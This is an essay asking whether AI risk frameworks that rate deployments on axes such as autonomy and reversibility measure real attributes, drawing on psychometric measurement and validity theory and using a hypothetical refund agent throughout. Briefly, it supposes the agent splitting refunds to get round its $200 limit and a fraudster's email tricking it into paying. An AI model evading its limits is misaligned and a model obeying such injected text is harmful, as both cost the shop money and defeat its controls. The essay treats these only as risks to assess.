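# Do Frameworks That Rate AI Deployments on a Few Risk Axes Measure Real Dimensions?

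## What do frameworks with a few risk axes claim?

A risk framework for artificial intelligence (AI) is a scheme for deciding how much scrutiny a particular use of AI needs. Companies use these frameworks before they release a tool, and regulators use them to decide which rules apply. Many frameworks rate a deployment on a few risk axes, such as autonomy, impact or reversibility. A risk axis is a single property ordered from less to more. A deployment is an AI system together with its tools, permissions, users and setting. The definition includes the setting because the same model can answer trivia questions for one company and move money for another.

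Risk axes could measure properties that exist independently of the framework, as a thermometer measures temperature. They could also be like hotel star ratings, which depend on the inspectors' checklist, so that a different checklist would give four stars to different hotels. Both kinds of scale put things in order from low to high, but the difference determines what one may do with the scores.

Suppose an online shop runs an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools to act as well as answer. The agent reads customers' email and issues refunds of up to $200 by itself. It prepares larger refunds for a staff member to approve or reject. How risky is this deployment, and on what scale?

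### Frameworks that use axes

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents on four dimensions, each running from level 0 to level 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it. Goal complexity is how elaborate a goal the agent can pursue, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They chose these dimensions by looking for what seven definitions of an agent from computer science share, though they concede that generality is not explicit in all of them. They adapted the autonomy levels from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars.

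The efficacy scale is more complex than the other three. A rater judges how much the agent can change its surroundings (observation only, minor, intermediate or comprehensive impact) and whether those surroundings are simulated, mediated (the agent reaches the world only through people) or physical. A grid combines the two judgments into one level. Agents that only observe get 0 in every environment. If the other three impact levels and the three environments are each numbered 1 to 3 in the order listed, every remaining cell equals impact plus environment minus one. An agent with minor impact in the physical world therefore gets 3, the same as an agent with intermediate impact in a mediated setting.

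Kasirzadeh and Gabriel tried the scheme on four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The refund agent's autonomy level and environment are both hard to classify. At autonomy level 3, an agent does most tasks alone but needs human input for critical decisions. At level 4, it does everything alone in certain circumstances, with human oversight outside them. The $200 limit fits either description. The environment is not purely mediated, because a small refund reaches the customer's bank account with no human in between. But a physical environment requires the agent to handle tangible objects, and the refund agent handles none.

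The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has a much broader scheme. It classifies AI systems under five dimensions: People & Planet, Economic Context, Data & Input, AI Model, and Task & Output (OECD, 2022). These dimensions are headings that group 37 criteria. They are not axes in the strict sense, because nothing can have more or less Economic Context. Some criteria, such as industry and type of model, have unordered answers. Others have ordered ones, such as action autonomy, which has four levels: the system cannot act on its output, acts if a human agrees, acts unless a human vetoes, or acts with no human involvement. The refund agent is at the highest level for a $40 refund and two levels lower for a $400 one.

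Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, classify risks, whereas the other schemes classify systems. Their MIT-led database holds 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Its "Causal Taxonomy" classifies each risk by three properties: entity (whether a human or an AI system caused it), intent (whether the outcome was expected or unexpected) and timing (whether it occurred before or after deployment). Each property also has an "other" category for unclear or mixed cases. The taxonomy can classify the refund agent's possible failures, but not the agent as a whole. If the agent misreads an email and pays twice, the risk counts as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. If a fraudster words an email to trick the agent into paying, it counts as human, intentional and post-deployment.

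*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) similarly describes large-scale dangers, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, along seven dimensions. Two, intent and entity, overlap with the MIT dimensions. The other five are competency, polarity, linearity, reach and order. Most of the seven have only two values. For example, polarity is either single-agent or multi-agent.

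*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) is written for companies that build agents for their own use. A reviewer scores the agent 1, 2 or 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, action authority, blast radius (how many people a failure would reach), persistence (how long the agent remembers) and reversibility. Autonomy also gets a separate five-level rating. The framework then places the agent in one of three tiers, each with its own controls. These include documentation and audit logs in the bottom tier and outside validation in the top tier.

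ARC averages an agent's twelve scores, but the average never affects its tier. An agent goes in the top tier if any score is 3 or if it has full autonomy on the five-level rating. Otherwise, it goes in the middle tier if its highest score is 2 and in the bottom tier if every score is 1. The rules also put an agent in the middle tier if its average is 1.5 or more, but such an agent must have a score above 1, which already keeps it out of the bottom tier. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' statement that averaging separates the middle tier from the bottom one.

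The refund agent's tier depends on how a reviewer reads the rubric. "Full transaction execution authority" scores 3, and if a reviewer thinks a $200 refund qualifies, that answer alone puts the agent in the top tier. Another reviewer might say that a capped authority is less than full. The paper's worked examples do not settle the question. They place typical tool-using agents in the top tier, along with typical autonomous agents, a type that includes customer service agents resolving tickets independently. But they place a typical transaction agent in the middle tier and give it a 1 for action authority, the score for "read-only or advisory" systems, even though the paper defines transaction agents by their ability to execute financial or commercial actions. Liu and colleagues do advise companies to score their actual system rather than infer a tier from its type.

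### Tiers from a list of uses

The European Union's AI Act also sorts systems into risk tiers, but mostly without rating them on a few axes. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) describe three tiers in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. The Act prohibits some practices, such as inferring emotions in the workplace for anything other than medical or security purposes. It treats a system as high-risk if EU product-safety law already covers the product or if the use appears in Annex III, a list of critical areas and use cases. All other systems count as minimal risk. The Council of the EU also lists a "limited risk" level for systems, such as chatbots, that must meet transparency obligations. Gasiola and colleagues leave it out because legal scholars have argued that it is not a distinct level.

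Shop refunds are not on the list. *Risk levels*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, puts customer service chatbots among the applications that face no rules or minimal ones. If the same agent granted small loans instead, with the same tools and the same staff approval above $200, it would move into a high-risk area, although its position on an autonomy axis would not change.

Risk axes do help decide which uses enter or leave the high-risk class. When the European Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it has to weigh, among other things, how autonomously the system acts and whether a human can override it. Providers can also take a listed system out of the high-risk class if they judge that it poses no significant risk in practice. That judgment should rest on the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Gasiola and colleagues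 found no official method for calculating that combination in either the 2021 impact assessment or the Commission's 2025 guidelines, and they warn of "risk hacking" by providers who choose their own method. There is still time to supply an official one, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems.

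### Label, index or measurement

Someone who rates the refund agent "high" on autonomy could mean any of three things, and each can go wrong in its own way.

An axis name such as "autonomy" might be just a handy label, a heading in a review form to make sure that somebody asks who approves what. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2024) give the clearest defence of this view in *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, which is about how organisations decide which systems their AI rules should cover. They follow the philosopher John Dewey in holding that people sort things in order to act successfully for some end. They call a yes-or-no classification a Switch, a set of risk levels a Ladder and a multi-dimensional scheme a Matrix. They judge all three by whether they are fit for purpose, simple and clear, and stable over time, not by whether they match some independent structure in the world.

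Calling an axis an index is a stronger claim. An index adds up several facts that its maker has chosen, as a cost-of-living index adds up the prices in a basket of goods. For the refund agent, an index could combine the payment limit, the number of refunds per day and the number of company systems the agent can reach. These facts need not have a common cause or even be correlated. Critics of an index will argue that it includes the wrong facts or weights them wrongly for its purpose.

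The strongest claim is that the rating measures an attribute that exists independently of the framework. One way to test this is to compare autonomy scales that two teams designed separately. If the claim is true, the scales should rank the same deployments in roughly the same order, because both measure the same attribute. If the rankings differ more than that, at least one scale is measuring something else, or there is no single attribute to measure.

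Psychologists have argued about claims of this last kind for more than a century, usually over intelligence and personality, and their terms are useful here. A construct is the abstract property that a rating is meant to capture. Because nobody can observe a construct directly, reviewers rely on indicators, which are observable facts that serve as evidence about it, such as the $200 limit or the share of refunds that no human looked at last month.

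Indicators are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together. The usual measure runs from −1 (a perfect straight-line relation in which one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect straight-line relation in which both rise together). In the table of four systems above, the correlation is about 0.94 between efficacy and goal complexity, and about 0.40 between efficacy and generality. Four hand-picked systems can't establish a general pattern. The calculation also assumes that the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, and nothing in the level descriptions supports that. A scale whose levels have an order but no known spacing is called ordinal, like finishing places in a race, which give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them.

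Ratings are reliable if they are consistent, for example if two reviewers who rate the refund agent separately agree on its level, and reviewers agree in the same way across many deployments. Validity is harder to establish, because it requires evidence that the score measures the intended construct. Two reviewers who rated autonomy by counting the words in the agent's instructions would agree perfectly, but their ratings would not measure autonomy.

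### What the authors say they are doing

Most of these frameworks claim less than their tables suggest. The OECD calls its framework a "user-friendly tool" for evaluating systems "from a policy perspective", and the uses it lists are practical: a common vocabulary, entries for public registries of algorithms, and a starting point for rules in particular sectors. According to the OECD's presentation slides (2022), more than 60 experts settled the design by consensus, then adapted it after more than 850 comments and survey responses. Consensus is better suited to choosing labels than to discovering an attribute. The OECD did consider measurement, though. In its consultation, the OECD (2021) asked whether people could classify systems "consistently & reliably", and in the final version it marked the criteria for which objective and consistent information is hard to get.

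Slattery and colleagues make a similarly modest label claim for the Causal Taxonomy. They call it descriptive, say that it simplifies a reality in which many harms come from the interaction between people and AI systems, and report that they have run no formal study of whether outsiders can apply it reliably. Chin sounds more ambitious and cites psychiatric diagnosis as a precedent for thinking in dimensions, but takes the seven dimensions from earlier writing on AI risk and attaches countermeasures to their values. The precedent shows that dimensional schemes can be useful for complicated subjects, but not that these seven dimensions are the right ones.

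It is less clear what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel claim. They call their dimensions "core constitutive properties" of AI agency, which sounds like a claim about what agents really are. But efficacy is defined as an index of two judgments, and they describe it as "a loose proxy for the causal power of an agent". They call the whole a "preliminary framework that characterizes AI agents for governance purposes". They would like to measure the dimensions and suggest ways to do it. One is empowerment, a number between 0 and 1 for how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later perceive. They would divide this range at 0.33 and 0.67 to recover their impact levels, but they give no reason for dividing it into thirds. For goal complexity they suggest several metrics, including the length of the tasks an agent can complete, the length of the shortest description of the goal, and the computing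 resources needed to reach it. These can disagree, since "Win this game of Go" is a very short description of a goal that takes an enormous amount of search. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that choosing and validating the metrics "remains a significant undertaking", so by their own account measurement is still a plan.

Only Liu and colleagues write as if their framework already measures risk. They say their rubric "robustly quantifies the risk", though they list scoring subjectivity among its limitations and say that users may interpret the rubric differently and get different results. Their tier rule is closer to an alarm than a measurement, because any one of twelve answers can trigger it by being the worst available. There is a good case for such a rule. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one, and the rule works with ordinal scores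 because it never adds them. But they also report averages. For autonomous agents the twelve scores average 2.33, which they take as confirmation that risk is spread broadly across the rubric. That average is meaningful only if a step from 1 to 2 on persistence adds as much risk as a step from 1 to 2 on blast radius, and Liu and colleagues give no argument that it does.

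## What would make an axis a real dimension?

A rating measures autonomy only if deployments differ in autonomy before anyone rates them, and if those differences help produce the indicators a reviewer observes. Psychologists have a standard equation for this causal claim. It implies a particular pattern of correlations, so data can contradict it. They also have two rival accounts, one in which the indicators make up the attribute and another in which the indicators affect one another.

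### One cause behind several indicators

Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, uses the autonomy that employees feel they have at work as an example. Employees rate statements such as "Making my own decisions". Those who feel more autonomous give higher ratings to all the statements, which is why the ratings correlate. Felt autonomy is a latent variable here, an attribute that nobody observes directly but that causes the indicators. Psychologists call this a reflective model, because the indicators reflect the attribute. It has one equation for each indicator:

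indicator = loading × latent variable + error

The loading is the strength of the effect. The error covers everything else that moves the indicator, including mistakes in recording it.

A researcher could extract four indicators from the logs of several hundred AI agents: the share of tasks an agent finishes alone, the number of steps it takes between contacts with a person, the share of its own mistakes it repairs, and how rarely it asks for instructions. Suppose autonomy causes all four, with made-up loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and every variable has a standard deviation of 1. If the indicators' error terms are unrelated, any two indicators share only autonomy, so their correlation is the product of their loadings, which for the first two is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

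| Indicator (loading) | Steps between contacts (0.7) | Errors repaired (0.6) | Rarely asks (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished alone (0.8) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Steps between contacts (0.7) | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Errors repaired (0.6) | | | 0.30 |

Four indicators can be split into two pairs in three ways. Multiplying the two correlations in each split gives 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42. All three products must equal 0.168 because each contains every loading exactly once. In a real sample they would be only roughly equal, but large differences would be evidence against a single latent variable.

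In this example a large difference is quite likely. An agent contacts a person whenever it asks for instructions, so an agent that asks less often will tend to run longer between contacts, whatever its autonomy. If this direct link raised the correlation between the two indicators from 0.35 to 0.60, one product would rise to 0.288 and the other two would stay at 0.168. The model rules out such links because it assumes local independence, which means that the indicators are unrelated among cases with the same value on the latent variable. *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences* (Bollen, 2002) describes this as one of the most common ways to define a latent variable.

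The test needs at least four indicators. Three indicators have three correlations, which are just enough to calculate their three loadings, so none are left to check whether the model fits. Four indicators have six correlations and only four loadings, which makes that check possible. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each system a single autonomy level, which is too few indicators for this test.

Even indicators that pass might not lie on a continuous scale. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, point out that a model with distinct types can produce the same averages and correlations as a model with continuous dimensions. Suppose half of the agents work under close supervision and half work with none. If the loadings are the same, the indicators will have the same correlations as they would if supervision varied continuously. A six-level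 autonomy scale would then be a mistake, because there are only two kinds of agent. By the same mathematics, the five dimensions of personality that psychologists often use could be six types of person.

### Indicators that make up the score

Socioeconomic status works the other way round. Researchers build it from facts such as income, education and neighbourhood. As Borsboom and colleagues note, a pay rise increases someone's status, but an increase in status does not cause the pay rise. This is a formative model:

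construct = weight₁ × indicator₁ + weight₂ × indicator₂ + … + remainder

The remainder stands for whatever else contributes to the construct. Without it, the construct is a weighted sum, as an index is. Kruasom (2026) calls this a composite in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*.

Formative indicators, like the parts of any index, need not correlate, and they are not interchangeable. Dropping the payment limit from an index of blast radius changes what the index is about. By contrast, if a researcher drops one of four reflective indicators, the other three still measure the same attribute, though less precisely.

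Researchers can easily mistake one model for the other. Stenner, Burdick and Stone (2008), in *Formative and Reflective Models*, discuss a 1979 study by Perline, Wainer and Wright of 490 people and parole. Its nine yes-or-no items included having a high school diploma, having two or fewer earlier convictions, and planning to live with a spouse or children. Perline and colleagues used the Rasch model, a reflective model for yes-or-no items, to measure the ability to complete parole without violations. The model fitted the data overall, but a more specific check found that the items were seriously unstable. Stenner and colleagues think the items probably form an index anyway.

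A single trait, perhaps self-control, could lie behind both the diploma and the short criminal record. More correlations would not settle whether it does. Stenner and colleagues argue that researchers have to manipulate something and see what changes.

Edwards wants researchers to abandon formative measurement altogether, partly because the resulting scores are ambiguous. Survey designers reject a question that asks for a single rating of three different things, and he thinks asking three questions and merging the answers is no better. The merged score also depends on how much each part varies. If payment limits have a variance of 9 across agents, database access has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, an index that weights them equally gets 90% of its variance from payment limits.

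Edwards also objects to the way researchers find the weights. The indicators alone cannot determine them, so researchers have to add at least two effects of the construct and estimate the weights from those. Weights that best predict customer complaints would produce a different "blast radius" from weights that best predict financial losses. When a construct keeps its name but changes its meaning in this way, psychologists call it interpretational confounding. Edwards adds that the formative model treats its indicators as free of error, though even reported income contains some. He also argues that the model is wrong to treat indicators as causes of the construct when they are parts of it, because parts do not cause the whole.

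Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, gives the defenders' reply that if the meaning shifts, the researcher has the wrong model. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007), in *Is Formative Measurement Really Measurement?*, answer that researchers typically cannot detect this mistake in practice. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, maintain that reflective indicators are open to the same confounding, and that constructs exist independently of their measures whichever kind of indicator a researcher uses.

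The most convincing argument in this exchange comes from Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015), in *Calling Models With Causal Indicators "Measurement Models" Implies More Than They Can Deliver*. They agree with the defenders that psychologists adopt reflective models too readily, but they deny that a set of causes can measure its effect. The same causes can be combined in infinitely many ways, and nothing about the causes themselves favors one combination. A latent variable's effects do identify it, because it is their only common cause. Once a model includes enough effects, the causes add nothing to the measurement.

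This problem does not affect an index whose author fixes the weights in advance, since those weights cannot shift with the choice of outcome. Rhemtulla and colleagues accept such scores and object only to the idea that the parts "measure" the total. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses*, which is about the psychiatric criteria for addiction, calls formative models "measurement by fiat", because the analyst or some other authority decides what counts. The author of a risk index also decides what counts. Edwards's complaint about ambiguity still applies, and publishing the components next to the total remedies it.

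### Indicators that affect one another

In a network model, symptoms occur together because they cause one another, and there is no latent variable. *Mental disorders as networks of problems*, a review of research on psychiatric symptoms, gives the example of depression, in which fatigue may lead to insomnia and insomnia to trouble concentrating. *A new conception and subsequent taxonomy of clinical psychological problems* explains that, on this view, the symptoms are parts of the disorder and do not measure it.

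Something similar could happen with the refund agent. It handles small refunds well for a month, so the shop raises its limit. Fewer cases now reach the staff, and the shop moves some employees to other work. The remaining staff have less time for each large refund and approve it less carefully. If many shops went through this, high limits, thin staffing and hasty approvals would correlate across deployments, even though no underlying level of autonomy caused all three.

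Good statistical fit cannot rule this out. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) shows that one class of network models gives exactly the same probabilities for a set of yes-or-no observations as one class of latent variable models. But the two classes predict different results when somebody intervenes.

| Model | Must the indicators correlate? | What happens if someone changes one indicator directly? |
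|---|---|---|
| Reflective | Yes, and with one latent variable the products must match | The latent variable and the other indicators stay the same |
| Formative | No | The score changes, but the other indicators need not |
| Network | Yes, where links connect them | The indicators that it affects change too |

Interventions are easier with software than with people. A developer can copy an agent, remove one tool from the copy and run both versions on the same thousand emails. But this would not reveal the whole network in the refund example, because some of its links involve the staff. To see those links, the shop would have to change the limit and watch what its employees do.

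*Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology* objects to networks on the grounds that something must explain why certain components belong to an attribute and others do not. A network of autonomy might include the speed of approvals and leave out the agent's language. The links between components do not justify that choice alone, so whoever draws the network needs some idea of autonomy beforehand.

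### When can a rating be wrong?

Suppose one reviewer rates the refund agent's autonomy at level 3 and another rates it at level 4. For Borsboom and colleagues, whether one of them must be wrong depends on whether autonomy exists independently of the ratings. They argue that anyone who uses a latent variable model has already assumed that the attribute does.

Their argument starts from the fact that psychologists use the same name for the latent variable in the equation and for a score that the researcher computes, usually a weighted sum of answers. The researcher treats the score as an estimate of the latent variable, which assumes that there is something to estimate.

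Latent variable models are designed to test whether different questions measure the same thing. An operationalist would say that there is nothing beyond the score, which makes that test meaningless. Each set of questions would define its own variable, so questions A and B would measure one thing, questions B and C would measure another, and it would make no sense to ask whether all three measure the same thing.

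Borsboom and colleagues argue against the constructivist view that the latent variable is a useful fiction. On that view, they say, there is no reason to prefer a reflective model to a formative one, since only the reflective model treats the attribute as prior to the answers. They also argue that the theory's account of error presupposes a true ranking. John can score higher than Jane on an intelligence test when Jane is in fact more intelligent, and the theory can even give the probability of this mistake.

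Their last argument is about what it means to assume that a model is true. Sometimes a model with one latent variable and a model with two fit any data equally well. If "true" means only "fits the data", assuming that one model is true is the same as assuming that the other is. A researcher could then estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming that there is only one.

In *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, Peterson discusses the philosopher Hood's objection that proposing a hypothesis does not commit anyone to believing in the things it mentions. On this view, a researcher can test a reflective model and keep an open mind about whether the attribute exists. Peterson agrees, but rejects Hood's further claim that researchers must believe that evidence could, in principle, justify a hypothesis about something unobservable.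 Peterson thinks they need only believe that evidence could show that the hypothesis fits the observations.

Peterson's main example uses 1,200 people's answers to twelve statements about their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness at work. A model that uses four statements for each need and a model that uses two both meet the usual standards of fit. Peterson treats them as rival explanations and concludes that the evidence cannot justify believing both. This example is weaker than Hood's objection, because a realist can say that the two models are a longer and a shorter questionnaire about the same three needs. They are rivals only if the statements define the needs, which a realist denies.

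Hood's objection limits the argument for realism, but Borsboom and colleagues accept much of that limit themselves. They say that a model's good fit to the data does not oblige anyone to believe that its latent variable exists. They treat the variable's existence as part of the hypothesis, which may be false. Still, anyone who calls a rating mistaken assumes that a correct one exists. If autonomy is an attribute of the refund agent, the two reviewers should collect more evidence about the agent. If it is only a label, more evidence may never settle their disagreement, and the framework's authors should rewrite the level descriptions.

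### Differences between systems and processes inside one

A single dimension of autonomy could separate deployments without each deployment containing some quantity of autonomy that makes it act as it does. Borsboom and colleagues show why by imagining Einstein taking an intelligence test. Asked to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, he reads the numbers, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two and writes 13. None of these steps is intelligence, which is a concept for describing how people differ. A model of those differences does not describe how any one person arrives at an answer.

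Borsboom and colleagues report simulations by Molenaar and colleagues that support the same point. Each simulated person had a separate model, with one latent variable for one person, two for another, and so on. When the researchers compared people at a single moment, a model with one or two latent variables fitted the data excellently, even if it was wrong for most of the individuals.

AI systems differ from one another at least as much as people do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools the same autonomy level, although choosing moves in Go has little in common with using software to carry out a request. The refund agent reads an email, looks up the order, compares the amount with $200 and calls the payment tool. Autonomy is not one of these steps, so saying that the agent overpaid because it is highly autonomous does not explain the overpayment. An investigator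 would still have to find out which step went wrong.

With height, by contrast, a change within one person has the same effect as a difference between two people. Platform shoes help a short person reach a high shelf, just as being born taller would. Borsboom and colleagues call an attribute locally homogeneous if the same dimension describes both kinds of variation, and they suggest that mood may be an example. If the dimension differs from one individual to the next, the attribute is locally heterogeneous. If it separates individuals but hardly varies within any of them, as a very stable trait would, it is locally irrelevant. Anyone who recommends lowering an agent's autonomy because less autonomous agents cause less harm is assuming that a change in one agent's autonomy has the same effect as a difference in autonomy between agents.

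With AI systems, researchers can test parts of this that psychologists must assume. Suppose that 70% of people at some level of intelligence answer a question correctly. Each of them might have a 70% chance of getting it right, or 70% might always get it right and the rest never. To find out which, a psychologist would have to ask each person the same question many times and erase the memory of it in between. An agent's developer can do almost exactly that by restarting the agent from the same state a thousand times. The developer can also vary the approval threshold from $0 to $1,000 and see whether the agent changes in the same ways that it differs from other agents. These tests cover only the software, because the staff around it can't be returned to an earlier state.

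### Settings that anyone can look up

The dispute over realism concerns attributes that nobody can observe directly, but many of the facts that matter for AI risk can be observed. Somebody at the shop entered the $200 limit on a settings page, where an auditor can read it. The limit is real by any ordinary standard. If it works, it stops a $201 refund no matter what a reviewer writes about the agent.

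Bollen proposes calling a variable latent in a given sample if at least some cases have no observed value for it. By this definition, temperature was latent until accurate thermometers existed. A payment limit is not latent, because its value can be observed from the day somebody sets it. *Confirmatory Composite Analysis* makes a related distinction between concepts that researchers assume exist in nature, such as abilities, and design concepts, which people make for a purpose.

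An auditor can still get a setting wrong. Edwards warns that the income people report is not the income they earned. Similarly, a settings page may be out of date, or the agent may get around the limit by paying $150 twice for one order. The auditor can check by placing a test order, which requires no theory about a hidden cause.

Identifying a deployment's setting is easier than deciding where it belongs on an axis. The OECD's four levels of action autonomy are approval rules, and their order is fairly natural because each step requires less of the human. But suppose the shop lets the agent pay every refund immediately and has an employee check one in ten the next day, while another system gives a human ten seconds to veto each payment. Both rules are facts about the deployments, but which one counts as more autonomous depends on what the framework is for.

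### Which model fits which axis

Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) observe that many researchers automatically assume a reflective model. This assumption is a poor default for AI risk axes because few of them describe a plausible common cause.

| What the axis describes | Suitable model | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions, approval rules, payment limits, how long an agent keeps data | None needed: a design setting | Read the setting and try to get round it |
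| Blast radius, efficacy, overall risk | Formative, as an index with fixed weights | Ask whether the parts and weights suit the purpose |
| Ability to work without help, range of tasks an agent can handle | Reflective, as a hypothesis | Compare four or more indicators, then intervene |
| How limits, trust and oversight change together | Network | Change one and follow the others |

Efficacy is an index because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel construct it from a grid of impact and environment, and the score doesn't depend on whether the two correlate. Goal complexity is harder to classify. If it were a single latent variable, the measures they suggest for it should rise and fall together, but winning at Go scores low on one and high on another. Until someone has data on many systems, reporting those measures separately is safer.

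Autonomy appears in the table twice, once as permission and once as ability. Kruasom argues that one label can need different models when its definition or purpose changes, and this is such a case. The refund agent may be able to handle a $5,000 refund alone, but the shop does not allow it to. Raising the limit would change the agent's permission but not its ability.

Ability is the best candidate for a latent variable, but the four indicators from the agents' logs would also reflect what each agent is permitted to do. An agent that has to wait for approval cannot finish a task alone, however capable it is, so differences in permissions could make several of the indicators correlate even if the agents were equally able. To measure ability, a researcher would first have to give every agent the same permissions.

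## What evidence do validity standards ask for?

Giving every agent the same permissions would rule out the possibility that some scored higher on ability because they had more permissions. Other explanations would remain. For example, the best scorers might have been trained on similar tasks. Psychologists have studied what evidence can rule out such explanations for about seventy years, and they still disagree about what that evidence has to establish.

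### Four accounts of validity

An employer can check a typing test against how well people later type at work, but no comparable standard exists for anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposes validating a test of anxiety through a nomological network, a set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. Researchers derive predictions from the network and check them.

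In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt people's thinking, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Of the two, only proneness to anxiety explains this pattern.

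For AI deployments, one might predict that agents with higher autonomy ratings get more done at night, when no staff are on duty. An agent's autonomy rating should also rise when the company removes an approval step, and stay the same when the company rewrites the product brochure. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists test such networks of predictions, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

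People who define a construct differently cannot rely on the same evidence to validate a test of it. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Autonomy has the same problem if one company uses the word for what an AI system is permitted to do and another uses it for what the system is able to do.

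Researchers can also use the network to correct the judgments it started from. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted early thermometers because the readings roughly matched what they felt. Thermometers then gave more regular results than touch, such as stable melting points, and physicists eventually explained why they work. People now trust a thermometer even when the room feels warmer than it reads. Expert ratings of autonomy could likewise be a rough starting point that better measures later replace.

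Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in the 1980s that validity is a single overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. He therefore included the consequences of testing in validity. On his account, if a regulator audits every agent above autonomy level 3, the effects of those audits are relevant to the validity of the rating.

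Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, turned validation into an argument with explicit steps. For the refund agent, a reviewer first reads the settings and assigns level 3. The shop then infers that other reviewers would assign the same level, that the level describes how the agent behaves with real customers, and that an agent at this level needs monthly checks but no outside audit. Each step needs its own support, since even perfect agreement between reviewers would not show that monthly checks are enough. Kane also held that modest claims need less evidence, so a company that uses "autonomy" only as a heading to prompt questions about approvals has little to prove.

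Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think this approach confuses being valid with having evidence of validity. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. People use evidence to find out whether these conditions hold. This definition applies the realism about latent variables that they had defended a year earlier.

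A rating can be valid under one account and invalid under another. Suppose reviewers unwittingly give higher autonomy ratings to agents from small vendors, whose software has more bugs. The ratings would then predict overpayments quite well. Kane could accept them for forecasting overpayments, though not as a description of autonomy. Cronbach and Meehl's method would expose the mistake once someone compared agents from the same vendor. Messick would also ask how the ratings affect small vendors. For Borsboom and colleagues, the ratings are invalid as a measure of autonomy, however well they predict overpayments, because differences in autonomy don't cause the differences in ratings.

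The disagreement matters most for indexes such as blast radius, which need not reflect an underlying attribute. By the 2004 definition, such an index may be useful but does not measure an attribute. Kane could still call its interpretation valid for deciding which deployments to review first.

### The five kinds of evidence

In the United States, the usual reference on validity is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. AERA (education researchers), APA (psychologists) and NCME (measurement specialists) publish it together. In 2024 they appointed a committee to revise the 2014 edition (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024), and in 2026 AERA and NCME were still inviting their members to comment.

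The 2014 edition follows Messick in treating validity as a single concept and resembles Kane in treating validation as an argument. It defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use, so it is a mistake to call a test or a risk framework valid without naming both the interpretation and the use. The evidence can come from five sources, and which ones a developer needs depends on the developer's claims.

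Content evidence concerns whether the questions cover the construct and nothing else. An autonomy rubric with questions only about approval rules leaves out what happens when the refund agent splits a $300 refund into two payments of $150. Opacity is how hard it is to find out why a system did what it did. A rubric that covers only whether the developer has published the model would be too narrow, because a shop can run a published model and still be unable to explain a refund. The *Standards* calls these gaps construct underrepresentation. The opposite fault, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when something outside the construct affects the score, such as how well the vendor writes its documentation. Specialists can look for both faults by matching each question to a written definition of the construct.

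Response processes are what people do when they produce a score, including how raters reach their ratings. Raters should apply the criteria and ignore everything else, as an essay marker should ignore handwriting. To check this, a framework's developer could ask reviewers to think aloud as they rate. Or the developer could give half of the reviewers a description of the refund agent that calls it an "autonomous teammate", and the other half a description with identical facts that calls it a "refund script". If the first group chooses higher levels, the name is affecting the rating.

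Evidence about internal structure comes from the relations between items. If several items in a framework are meant to reflect one level of opacity, their correlations should pass the test of matching products for a single latent variable.

The items should also work in the same way for different kinds of system. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give its definition as an equation:

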